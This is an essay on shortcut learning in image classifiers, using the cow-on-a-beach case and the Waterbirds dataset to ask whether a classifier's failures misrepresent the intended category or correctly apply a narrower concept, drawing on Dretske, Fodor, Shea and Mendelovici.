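# Shortcut learning: error about the intended category, or correct use of a narrower concept?

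## What shortcut learning is and why its failures can be described in two ways

Shortcut learning is a way in which machine-learning systems fail. In training, a system learns to sort examples correctly by a feature that only accompanies the thing its makers want it to recognise, and it makes mistakes when one appears without the other. The standard example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. It tagged the cow in a pasture correctly, but "cow" was not among its top five labels when the setting was a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave what has become the common interpretation of the case, that a network can appear to classify cows perfectly well while using grass to predict "cow".

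Three photographs only illustrate the point. The story has also gained details in the retelling. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), drawing on a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, describes a classifier that mistakes a cow on a yellow background for a camel. Beery and her co-authors took their measurements on wildlife images, which they collected from twenty camera traps. These cameras stay in one place and take pictures automatically, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. Their classifier got 19.06% of images wrong at camera locations it had seen in training and 41.04% at new locations.

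A classifier is a program that takes an input, here an image, and returns a label from a fixed list. The rule it follows comes from training, not from a developer writing it down. Developers gather images that people have labelled, and a training algorithm searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss ℓ(θ; (x, y)) over all pairs of an image x and its label y. The loss is a number that grows as the program's output departs from the label. The word "cow" enters this procedure only as a label on some of the images.

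The training distribution is the population from which the labelled examples come. If photographers mostly find cows in fields, then grass is correlated with the label "cow" in that population. Developers usually set aside a random part of the data for testing. The same correlations hold there, so a program that identifies cows by the grass passes the test. An out-of-distribution test uses images from a population with different correlations, such as cows on beaches, and the same program fails.

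### The word "intended" in the definition

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by narrowing down the set of all possible decision rules, meaning all ways of assigning labels to inputs. Only some rules fit the training images, and only some of those also fit new images from the same distribution. A shortcut is a rule that fits both but fails on images from a different distribution, where what they call the intended solution still works.

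In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved this problem in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and when they varied position independently of shape, it did no better than chance. Most people would have used shape, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that no network could infer the difference from those training images.

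Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. They list three definitions in use: a feature that predicts well until the distribution shifts, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. For their own definition, they first define a "core" feature as one that takes the same value on two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same true label. A shortcut is then a feature that a model wrongly relies on more than some other feature, as measured on pairs of inputs where the two features disagree.

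This definition of a core feature seems not to depend on anyone's intentions, but it needs a true label for every input in the sample space. If the space held only cows on grass and other animals off it, grass would satisfy the definition just as well as being a cow does. Grass is ruled out because the space also includes cows on beaches, and someone has to have labeled them "cow".

Other papers from 2026 give their own definitions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that act on verbal instructions, uses the word "intended" in its notation. Its intended policy chooses an action from the instruction and the relevant part of the scene, while a shortcut policy uses an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) call a feature spurious if it carries information about the target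 in training that the core feature lacks, but carries no such extra information in deployment. Their target is the measured performance of optimisation algorithms, so they can find the right answer for altered problems by rerunning the algorithms. With image labels, a zoologist can settle whether the animal on the beach is a cow, but not whether the classifier's label was about cows.

Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers to see how researchers decide whether a correlation is spurious. Only 12 relied on a causal definition, the one we would expect from statistics. The others judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data (44% of papers), whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it does harm (28%) or whether a human would use it (18%), and some papers used more than one of these criteria. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer wanted and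 is rarely a property of the data. That seems right as a description of the literature. But the developer's standard may still be the classifier's own, just as a stuck fuel gauge is wrong by its own scale even though its makers chose that scale.

### Waterbirds

The cow is a poor example because an outsider cannot inspect the correlations in a commercial tagger's training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which the correlation is known exactly. They cut birds out of photographs sorted by species and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled birds on their list of seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, grebes and mallards, "waterbird" and all the rest "landbird". In the training set, they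 put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) describes the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, as the most commonly used benchmark for studying spurious correlations.

The training set has 4,795 images. The breakdowns in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) and *ExMap* (2024) agree on the four groups:

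- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 184 landbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land
- 1,057 waterbirds on water

The intended category, the one the designers and labellers had in mind, is waterbird. The water background is a proxy feature, meaning one that went with the intended category in training without defining it. In the training set, 98.4% of the images with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the bird. Half of the test images are therefore cue-conflict images, in which the bird and the background indicate different labels. Networks trained in the ordinary way are much less accurate on some of these images than they are on average.

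Waterbirds has only two labels and the network must choose one, so any waterbird it doesn't label "waterbird" it labels "landbird". This makes its failures easier to interpret than the failure with the cow. When a tagger leaves "cow" out of its top five labels, its output is arguably not false. Geirhos and colleagues also report the opposite failure, in which a network captions an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and that does look like a false statement.

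*MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in the dataset are labelled "waterbird" because of similarities between species names, and it provides a corrected version. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which appears to follow the original labels, wrongly marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. A careless text search probably caused these errors, since all three names contain the letters "tern" and terns are on the list of seabirds. Even before training, then, the labels differ slightly from the category the designers intended. The counts below treat the labels as correct.

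### What the output "waterbird" could mean

The content of an internal state or output is what it represents, which determines what would make it true or false. A state or output misrepresents when its content is false of the thing the system applies it to. Whether a network misrepresents a landbird on a lake when it outputs "waterbird" therefore depends on the content of that output, and there are at least four candidates. For each candidate, the table shows whether "waterbird" would be true of an image in each group, and how many training labels a classifier would match if it applied that content without error.

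| Content of "waterbird" | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Training labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird is a waterbird | true | true | false | false | 4,795 (100%) |
| The background is water | true | false | true | false | 4,555 (95.0%) |
| Waterbird and water background | true | false | false | false | 4,739 (98.8%) |
| Waterbird or water background | true | true | true | false | 4,611 (96.2%) |

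People who defend the classifier sometimes say that it has learned a narrower concept than the one intended. Only "waterbird and water background" is narrower, because it covers some waterbirds but not all, and nothing else. "Waterbird or water background" is wider. "The background is water" is neither, because it excludes waterbirds in the forest and includes landbirds on the lake.

The difference determines which failures can be reinterpreted as correct. Suppose a network labels a landbird on water "waterbird" and a waterbird on land "landbird", where "landbird" means only that "waterbird" does not apply. If "waterbird" refers to the background, both labels are correct. If it refers to the narrower concept, a waterbird on water, the label for the waterbird on land is correct, but the label for the landbird on water is still wrong. With the wider concept, the label for the landbird on water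 is correct and the other is wrong. So if a network fails in both directions, a narrower concept is not enough to support the claim that all its shortcut failures are correct applications of a concept.

In the actual training set, the candidates give different labels to 240 images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land and 184 show landbirds on water. If those are removed, the remaining 4,555 form a perfect confound, meaning that the proxy feature goes with the intended category in every image. All four contents then match every training label, so a network could reach zero loss with any of them, and counting its training successes would not favour one over another.

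### Two descriptions of the same failure

Animals show the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to run a maze, seemingly by telling apart similar colours, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication about events in the early 1990s, so it deserves some caution. Few people would say that the rats had false beliefs about colour. They had correctly learned something about odours, and the experimenters had mistaken it for colour discrimination.

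One can describe the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues discuss in the same way. It did well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It recognised hospitals nearly perfectly. But its output was a prediction about whether a patient had pneumonia, and doctors would have read it that way. A patient with clear lungs whom it marked as ill could rightly have called that prediction false.

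Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs normally cause a certain state in an animal's head, but certain foxes passing at dusk cause it too. Intuitively, the state means "dog" and the animal mistook the fox for a dog. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or fox", and the animal made no mistake. Any error can be redescribed this way, so a theory that allows such redescriptions leaves no room for error. The problem is to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or fox".

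Shortcut learning complicates the philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal that the learning period fixes the content. The proposal is appealing in the simplest version of the fox story, where the animal learned on dogs alone and the foxes came later. In Waterbirds, however, water was behind 95% of the waterbirds during learning, and the network may well have learned to respond to it.

There are three positions on what the network's output "waterbird" means. On the first, it means waterbird, so the network misrepresents a landbird on a lake when it labels the bird "waterbird". On the second, training gave the network a different concept, about backgrounds or about birds and backgrounds together, and the network applies that concept correctly, although its makers wanted another answer. On the third, training never settled on one of these meanings, so when an image fits one but not another, the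 output is neither a misrepresentation nor a correct application of a concept.

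## How a learning period is supposed to fix content and make error possible

To choose between these positions, we need an account of what gives a state its content. The simplest is a dispositional theory, on which a word or an internal state means whatever property its user is disposed to apply it to. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, calls the crude version of this theory hopeless. He imagines someone who means horse by "horse" but who, on a dark enough night, would also apply the word to a horsey-looking cow. Intuitively, that would be a mistake, but on this theory the word means "horse or cow" and is true of the cow. This is the disjunction problem again, since the theory rules out error by definition.

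The objection comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), whose main example is arithmetic. Someone who means addition by "+" ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Whether they will is another matter, since people miscalculate. Kripke concludes that the relation between meaning and later use is "normative, not descriptive", in the words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes. (He also argues that any finite record of use fits many different rules, which bears on whether training fixes a single content at all.)

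On the crude theory, "waterbird" means whatever the network labels "waterbird", so every network is 100% accurate on any Waterbirds test set, however many landbirds it puts in that class. Comparing it with other networks would not help. Boghossian points out that a cow that can fool one person in the dark can fool 17,000 similar people, so the whole community is disposed to make the same mistake. Likewise, ten networks that learned from the same photographs may all label the landbird on the lake "waterbird".

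A better dispositional theory would count only the dispositions people have under good conditions, such as daylight. Boghossian puts the requirement in a formula. For any subject S and concept R, there must be conditions O such that

O → (S judges that x is R → x is R).

Under conditions O, S applies the concept only to things that fall under it. The theorist must specify conditions that exclude error without mentioning meaning, belief or truth, since the theory is meant to explain these. Boghossian argues that nobody can do this. Someone who sees a currawong in perfect light may still take it for a magpie because they believe that magpies look like that, that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called it a magpie. To exclude all such background beliefs, the theorist would have to say which beliefs they are, and that already requires a theory of content.

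This argument is weaker when applied to an image classifier. After training, an ordinary classifier's output depends only on the pixels and the parameters, so there are no changing background beliefs to exclude. We can even specify conditions under which a network that responds only to the background never mislabels a bird, by showing it only images in which bird and background agree. But under these conditions the network gives the label "waterbird" only to waterbirds and also only to images with water in the background, so the formula holds for both concepts. We can call these good conditions for recognising birds only if we have already decided that the network represents birds.

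Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gives an example with the same structure. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays constant, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays constant. He sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one of these and that the other is a background condition. He thinks a thermometer is different because it has a purpose. Function-based theories of content develop this idea.

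### Dretske's account of learning

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of a book he had published two years earlier, looks for the good conditions in the past, in the period when the subject learned the concept. He begins with a definition of information. A signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

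where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given its reading, the probability that there is some fuel left is 1.

Dretske gives three reasons for such a strict requirement. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, and still not carry the information that s is both. Information could also be lost in copying. If B makes A 0.91 probable and C makes B 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable. And any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red until you look. Dretske holds certain background conditions fixed, which he calls channel conditions, so these probabilities do not take every logical possibility into account. The spring in a voltmeter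 could go soft, but engineers ignore this when they say what the needle indicates.

By this standard, a water background in the actual Waterbirds training set does not carry the information that the bird is a waterbird, because only 85.2% of the images with that background show a waterbird. A label that the network assigns purely because of the background does not carry that information either.

Nothing can carry false information on this definition, so Dretske turns to learning to explain beliefs, which can be false. When someone sees an apple in a bowl, their experience carries information about its colour, its size and the other fruit. The belief that it is an apple leaves all of this out. Dretske describes learning a concept as acquiring the ability to extract one piece of information from many different experiences and put it into a single form. He compares it with a computer program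 that recognises the letter A, which must discard each letter's size, orientation and colour to give them all the same label. An image classifier fits this description well. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, which a Waterbirds network turns into one of two labels.

Dretske explains error by comparing concepts with the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water there because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information, and it still means this if a careless map-maker prints it over dry land. Nobody assigns such roles to brain structures, but Dretske thinks they acquire them through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and gives feedback on the child's answers, until a structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Later the child sees an aeroplane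 and says "bird". The aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird, so the child has falsely represented the aeroplane as a bird.

The structure must therefore respond only to birds during the learning period. Dretske writes, in a passage of his 1981 book that Fodor quotes, that teachers take special care to make the signals strong enough to deliver the required information. A teacher can take care that the gull is clearly visible in a photograph of a gull on the sea, but the network may still respond to the sea instead.

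### The property that causes the response

Dretske discusses a similar difficulty. Water contains oxygen as a matter of chemical law, so every sample that a teacher uses to teach a child the concept of water also carries the information that oxygen atoms are present. We therefore need a reason to say that the child has learned the concept of water rather than the concept of oxygen. Dretske answers that we can test the child on things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust and air. A child who doesn't call them "water" is not responding to oxygen. His general principle, the causal-responsibility condition, is that the properties "causally responsible for the child's positive response" determine what information the child responds to, and so which concept the child has acquired.

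When no law connects two properties, a neural state can more easily carry information about only one of them. Suppose that all the spheres around us happen to be plastic. Dretske holds that a state could still carry the information that something is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the state might depend on shape and not on material.

This example helps with perfect confounds, such as the one that would result from removing the 240 images in the Waterbirds training set in which bird and background disagree. If a network labelled all the remaining images correctly, and the frequencies in this dataset counted as probabilities, the output "waterbird" would carry the information that the bird is a waterbird and the background is water. On Fodor's reading of Dretske, the content of a state is the most specific information it carries, so the output would mean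 "waterbird on water", the narrower concept. Dretske can block this argument in the same way as with the plastic spheres. The backgrounds match the birds because someone chose the images that way, and no law prevents a gull from turning up in a bamboo forest. An output that depends on only one of the two, bird or background, carries information only about that one, so its content can still be settled under a perfect confound.

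Dretske's discussion of the child, however, contains two accounts of what fixes a concept's content. On the first, the content is the information that the examples and feedback developed the structure to carry. On the second, it is whatever property causes the response. Dretske can use both because he assumes that the teaching worked. He says that the child responds to water "if the training was reasonably successful". When a network learns a shortcut, its training succeeds only in the sense that its outputs match most of the labels, which sorted the images by bird. If that sorting fixes the content, "waterbird" means waterbird, and the network misrepresents the landbird on the lake. If the cause of the response fixes the content, and that cause is the water, the same output is true.

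Dretske's examples already contain this conflict. A child who calls an aeroplane "bird" has a false belief, whereas a child who called rust "water" would turn out to have learned a different concept from the one we meant to teach, even though both give the trained answer to something outside the category. Researchers treat a network's answers to cue-conflict images like the rust case when they use them to find out what the network responds to, but like the aeroplane case when they count them as errors about birds.

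One way to reconcile the examples is to ask what the relevant features indicated during the lessons. Suppose the child recognised birds by a winged silhouette against the sky. If there were no aeroplanes about, that silhouette carried the information that something was a bird, and the child's structure developed to carry that information. On this reading, the content is whatever information the features that drive the response carried in training, so the child can be wrong when an aeroplane later produces the same silhouette. But this doesn't make a purely background-driven Waterbirds network wrong about birds, because the water in the training images never carried the information that the bird was a waterbird.

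### Fodor's objections applied to a network

Fodor called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". One of his complaints is that learning has no principled end, no moment at which people stop practising a word and begin to use it in earnest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with children, who mix correct and incorrect uses of a word before they settle on one, if they ever do.

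A classifier's learning period has a clearer end. Developers run the training algorithm for some number of steps, save the parameters and stop updating them, so the network's response to one image doesn't affect its response to the next. They can look up the time of the last update in a log file. The boundary is less clear when developers later resume training on new data, or when they start from a network already trained on other images, because the network then has several learning periods. A deeper problem is whether the boundary can separate states that can be false from states that cannot, as Fodor wanted. The last update in a long training run usually changes the parameters very little. If the network labels a landbird on a lake "waterbird" both before and after that update, it is hard to see why only the later output could be false.

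Cummins (1989) makes several of the same objections in *Covariance II* and the chapter that follows it. He and Fodor both note that the theory covers only learned representations, so it doesn't explain how innate ones could be false. This limitation matters little for a network that started from random parameters. Cummins also points out that organisms learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If learning has to produce a perfect indicator, there may be no such thing as learning.

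A network's perfect record on its training set does not supply what Cummins thought was missing, because a perfect record on a finite set of images is not the lawful dependence that Dretske's definition requires. A large enough network can fit every label in a training set of 4,795 images, including the 240 in which the bird and background don't match. Of the four candidate contents discussed above, only "the bird is a waterbird" would then be consistent with all of its training outputs. But the network may have fitted the 240 exceptions using peculiarities of those particular photographs, and it may still label the next landbird on a lake "waterbird".

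Fodor thinks the real objection concerns what would have happened if the examples had been different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a student learns to produce a certain mental state when there is a dog. Immediately after graduating, the student sees a fox, which triggers the same state. The fox would also have triggered it if the student had seen the fox just before graduation. Lawful dependence includes what would happen in cases that did not arise, so the training established a correlation with dogs or foxes. The state therefore means "dog or fox", and the student is right about the fox.

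Dretske cannot easily set such cases aside, because he relies on them himself. In another paper, which Fodor cites, Dretske considers a planet that has both H2O and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there learns the concept of water only from samples of XYZ, and Dretske concludes that this person's concept also covers H2O.

We cannot return to a child's last lesson and show the child a fox, but we can do the equivalent with a network. Developers often save copies of the parameters during training, so an experimenter can load one from just before the last update, show the network an image of a landbird on a lake and record the output. The experimenter can also repeat the training from that point with the new image included. If the image is labelled "landbird" and the network favours "waterbird", the algorithm will adjust the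 parameters to make that response less likely, and the experimenter can measure how many corrections it takes to change the answer.

In Waterbirds, some of these cases actually occurred during training. The training set included landbirds on water, the equivalent of Fodor's foxes, with the label "landbird". Throughout training, when the network misclassified one, the algorithm adjusted it toward the correct label. Fodor's objection applies in its pure form only to a perfect confound, where the training set contains no such images.

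Such an experiment can confirm Fodor's premise that the network was already disposed to respond this way during training. His conclusion also requires the premise that responses to images which never occurred help to determine the content, and no experiment on the network can establish that. A defender of Dretske could reject this second premise by appealing to channel conditions. If the training procedure supplied only images with matching birds and backgrounds, a mismatched image was no more a relevant possibility than a soft spring in the voltmeter. On this view, the output carried the information that the bird was a waterbird during training, and became false when the conditions changed.

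This seems to be Dretske's best reply, but it has drawbacks. He concedes that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. If the match between birds and backgrounds is one of those conditions, the output carried the information that the background was water just as reliably. The argument for "waterbird on water" then works after all. The network would still be wrong about the landbird on the lake, but it would be right not to label a gull in the forest "waterbird".

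Cummins raises the counterfactual objection too. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a later discussion of both philosophers, likewise concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory yet has a generally accepted way to separate the causes that fix a state's content from the other things that trigger it.

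Fodor considers the reply that the state may mean "dog" because the teacher would have corrected a response to a fox during training but accepted a response to a dog. He rejects this because it makes content depend on the teacher's intentions rather than on correlations between the state and the world. It also gives up naturalism, by which he means explaining content without assuming any states that already have content. The teacher's intention to reward only responses to dogs already has content.

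Correcting a network during learning involves no intentions, because the algorithm only compares the output with a label in a file and changes the parameters. One could therefore try to explain content in physical terms, as depending on which responses the algorithm would have corrected. This works for labelled images, but for any other image, the correction depends on what label someone would have supplied. The Waterbirds labels, for example, apparently misclassify the Eastern Towhee as a waterbird. A network that gives a towhee that label is right if the actual labelling procedure sets the standard, but wrong if the designers' intention does. In the second case, the theory depends on an intention again.

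How much this matters depends on what the theory is meant to explain. Fodor wanted to explain how thoughts can have content in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such underived meaning with that of a stop sign, which means what it does because of a collective arrangement. The word "waterbird" on a screen can get its meaning the same way, and anyone who calls the output false by that conventional meaning doesn't need a learning period. Dretske's theory is needed for the stronger claim that training gave the network its own standard.

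### Errors made in training

*Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, a set of lecture notes covering Dretske's theory, records another objection, that if a state gets its content from what it responds to during learning, it cannot be in error during learning. This seems backwards, because learners make many mistakes at first and learning is supposed to reduce them. The notes suggest that an early mistake may be only a mismatch between what an organism does and what would be biologically good for it to do, which need not involve a false representation. They leave open whether this reply is plausible.

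For a network, the training loss measures a mismatch exactly. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network ignored the images and always gave "waterbird" a probability of 23.2%, its frequency in the training set. Its average loss would be about 0.54. Now suppose a network used only the background, and gave each label the frequency it has with that background. Its average loss would be

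−[1,057 ln 0.852 + 184 ln 0.148 + 3,498 ln 0.984 + 56 ln 0.016] / 4,795 ≈ 0.17.

Using the background alone therefore removes more than two thirds of the loss. About 72% of the remaining loss comes from the 240 images in which the bird and background don't match.

If "waterbird" means waterbird from the start, because the people who supplied the labels meant that by it, the remaining loss measures how inaccurate the network's outputs about birds still are. On Dretske's theory, the output has not yet acquired its content during training, so the loss measures only the distance from the labels. Those who think the network is acquiring a concept of water backgrounds have to accept the stranger conclusion that the algorithm keeps correcting the network for applying that concept properly until training ends.

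The calculation does not support any of these readings over the others. The algorithm treats the two labels as numbers, so the same training run would have produced the same parameters if the developers had called them "lake" and "forest". But renaming the labels would not have changed which images share a label, and in all 240 exceptions the label matches the bird, not the background.

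## The case that the classifier is wrong about the intended category

By Dretske's standard, a Waterbirds network that responds only to the background never carries the information that a bird is a waterbird. Anyone who thinks such a network is wrong about birds needs a theory that asks less of the training. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, offers one. On his definition, an item a in state F carries correlational information about an item b being in state G exactly when

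P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb).

Only 23.2% of the Waterbirds training images show a waterbird, but 85.2% of those with a water background do. A state inside the network that responds to water therefore carries correlational information about waterbirds. It also carries such information about water, the colour blue and, presumably, boats. Correlations this weak are very common, so Shea uses the task that the system performs to choose the one that matters.

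### Tasks and the correlations that explain them

Shea calls an output a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, reaching the same outcome from different inputs and despite interference. Second, either someone designed the system to produce it, or its past effects stabilised it through natural selection, learning or helping an organism to survive. A child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile has acquired a task function through learning alone.

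Shea counts only a system's actual history. He excludes outcomes that feedback would stabilise if the system produced them, because there are too many of them and because a success that hasn't happened yet cannot explain why the system behaves as it does now. This gives Dretske's defenders a reason to resist Fodor's objection about the fox, which depends on what would have happened in lessons that never took place.

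To show how tasks give states their content, Shea describes a simple machine that moves along a line to a point T, where it recharges its battery. One internal register varies with the machine's position and another with its distance from T, and the machine sets its speed accordingly. When it reaches T, the explanation is that both registers were correct. If noise disturbs the position register and the machine stops somewhere else, the explanation is that that register was wrong.

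A register represents the property whose correlation with it explains the machine's performance without depending on some further correlation. Suppose the machine measured its position by the brightness of a lamp at one end of the line (the lamp is not in Shea's example). The register would then vary with both brightness and position. But varying with brightness would help the machine reach T only because brightness varied with position, whereas varying with position would help it directly. So the register would represent position, and would be wrong about it if someone moved the lamp.

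### The grass and the cow

The argument about the cow classifier applies Shea's theory, which he tests on case studies from cognitive science, with grass in place of the lamp. Suppose that a state inside the classifier responds to grass and causes the output "cow". Training favoured outputs that matched the labels, and images had the label "cow" because they showed cows. Training therefore stabilised the task of labelling cows "cow". The state's correlation with grass contributed to this only because grass went with cows, but its correlation with cows explains the matches directly. So the state represents cows, and it misrepresents an empty green hillside when it causes the output "cow".

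Training counts as learning in Shea's sense, even though the algorithm never rewards a finished piece of behaviour and only shifts a large number of parameters slightly. His definition covers cases where a system acquired its disposition by producing something close to the outcome, and cases where the bad consequences of doing otherwise stabilised it. The loss works in both ways, because it falls as the output gets closer to the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions a still looser proposal by Justin Garson, on which keeping some things and discarding others can count as selection even if nothing makes copies of itself. That would suit a network, whose parameters don't reproduce.

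A classifier can label cows robustly even if it fails on beaches, because robustness comes in degrees and Shea expects a system to produce an outcome robustly mainly in the contexts that stabilised it. In the Waterbirds training set, a network that used only the background would correctly label 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds, whatever their species or pose. Shea also requires a useful correlation to hold only within some region, as long as it holds there for a single reason. The correlation between cows and grass meets this requirement because farmers keep cows where they can graze. The classifier's state is unreliable on beaches because they are outside that region, but this doesn't change what the state represents.

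The theory also allows different states in one network to have different contents, as the two registers in the machine do. An early state might represent grass, and a later state that depends on it might represent a cow. If an image showed a grassy hillside with no cow, the early state would be correct and the later one false. The shortcut would then resemble a bad inference from accurate evidence, like concluding from a light in the window that someone is at home. This description seems more natural than saying that the network mistakes grass for a cow.

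### Matching labels and recognising birds

The argument assumes that training stabilised the labelling of cows, but the training algorithm compares outputs only with entries in a file. Shea's example of a clapping child seems to support this objection. According to Shea, the function of the clapping is to make the parent smile, and the smile is itself the feedback. By analogy, the function of the classifier's outputs would be to match the file.

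Another of Shea's examples supports the opposite conclusion. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but Shea holds that only getting the grape does so directly. Some signal in the macaque's brain has to register the reward before the macaque can learn from it, yet we wouldn't say that the function of reaching is to produce that signal. But when a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its reward centres, producing the stimulation does seem to be the function of pressing, and Shea accepts that the rat acquires a new task function even though the stimulation does it no good. The difference may be that the macaque's reward depends on a grape, while the rat's depends only on the current. The Waterbirds labels are more like the macaque's reward, because they depend on the species in each photograph.

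Even if the objection succeeds and the output is about labels, a network that outputs "waterbird" for a landbird on a lake is still wrong. A new photograph has no entry in the file, so the output would have to be about the label that the labelling procedure would assign, which is "landbird". Whether the output is about birds or labels matters only when the procedure itself makes a mistake, as it apparently did with the Eastern Towhee, and most shortcut failures don't involve such a mistake. To show that the network was right about the landbird on the lake, a critic has to argue that its function concerned backgrounds, and the fact that the loss compares outputs with labels doesn't support that.

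### Look-alikes

Fodor raised a different problem for theories that derive content from selection. If every dog look-alike that an animal's ancestors met was a dog, detecting dogs and detecting dog look-alikes had the same effects on their survival. Selection could not have favoured one over the other, so it seems unable to explain why a state means "dog" rather than "dog look-alike".

Philosophers who base content on function give answers that lead to opposite verdicts on the classifier. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) summarises Ruth Millikan's view as the claim that a state represents whatever conditions made its use helpful to the organism's ancestors. A state triggered by food might then represent a good source of nutrients, even if the nutrients play no part in triggering it. The classifier's equivalent is the cow, because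 the presence of a cow made the output match the label. Karen Neander argues instead that a state represents the features the system was selected for responding to, such as small, dark, moving things for a frog that catches flies. On this view, the classifier's output probably represents grass. Shea takes both the production and the use of a state to matter for its content, so his theory is not simply a version of Millikan's, but his requirement that the correlation directly explain success favours the cow.

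The Waterbirds training set did include look-alikes, in the 240 images where bird and background don't match. If training had favoured responses to water as such, the output "waterbird" for a landbird on a lake would have lowered the loss, but it raised the loss. This is good evidence that the task was to classify birds. It also counts against the view that the task was only to label birds on matching backgrounds, because the algorithm corrected the network on the mismatched images too.

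A critic can reply that the correction didn't work. If the network still responds only to water at the end of training, then it never learned the task it was being trained for. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on teleological theories notes that the relevant notion of function allows for malfunction, so a pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even when it can't secrete any. But the faulty gland has that function because other pineal glands did secrete melatonin, and no earlier version of the network could tell a landbird on a lake from a waterbird. To avoid this difficulty, the functional argument has to rely on the network's success in labelling most birds correctly by using a feature that correlated with their category. That is a real success at labelling birds, but unlike the gland's failure, the network's failure on the remaining images doesn't result from a lost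 ability.

With a perfect confound, the training set lacks even the mismatched images. Suppose two teams label the 4,555 Waterbirds images in which bird and background agree, one looking only at the birds and the other only at the backgrounds. Their labels are identical, so if they use the same algorithm and start from the same random parameters, they get the same network. On the functional argument, the two networks still differ in content. Responding to water helped the first network because water went with the birds that determined its labels, and helped the second because its labels recorded the water itself. So when both give a landbird on a lake the output they learned for water images, the first is wrong and the second is right.

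According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who hold functional theories tend to agree that two physically identical beings can differ in what their thoughts refer to, because their histories or surroundings differ. If two identical networks can differ in the same way, no test on either one could establish that it was wrong. An investigator would have to find out how the team made the labels.

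### Errors that occur every time

A network that labels nearly every landbird on a lake "waterbird" is very consistent, but its consistency alone does not show that it is correctly applying some other concept. Mendelovici argues that consistency and truth are separate matters, and compares them to the reliability and validity of a test. A reliable test gives roughly the same result each time, whereas a valid test measures what it is meant to measure. Some people claim that the SAT, the American college admissions test, is bad at predicting success in college even though it gives the same students similar scores each time. If they are right, the test measures something, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income, but not what it is supposed to measure.

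She says a representation reliably misrepresents when it meets three conditions: some of its uses attribute a property P to objects, most or all of those objects lack P, and it makes this false attribution in the same types of circumstances on separate occasions. For example, if there are no colours, our experience is false every time we see a ripe tomato as red. Experiencing things as red could still help us find a car in a car park, so a representation can be useful without being true.

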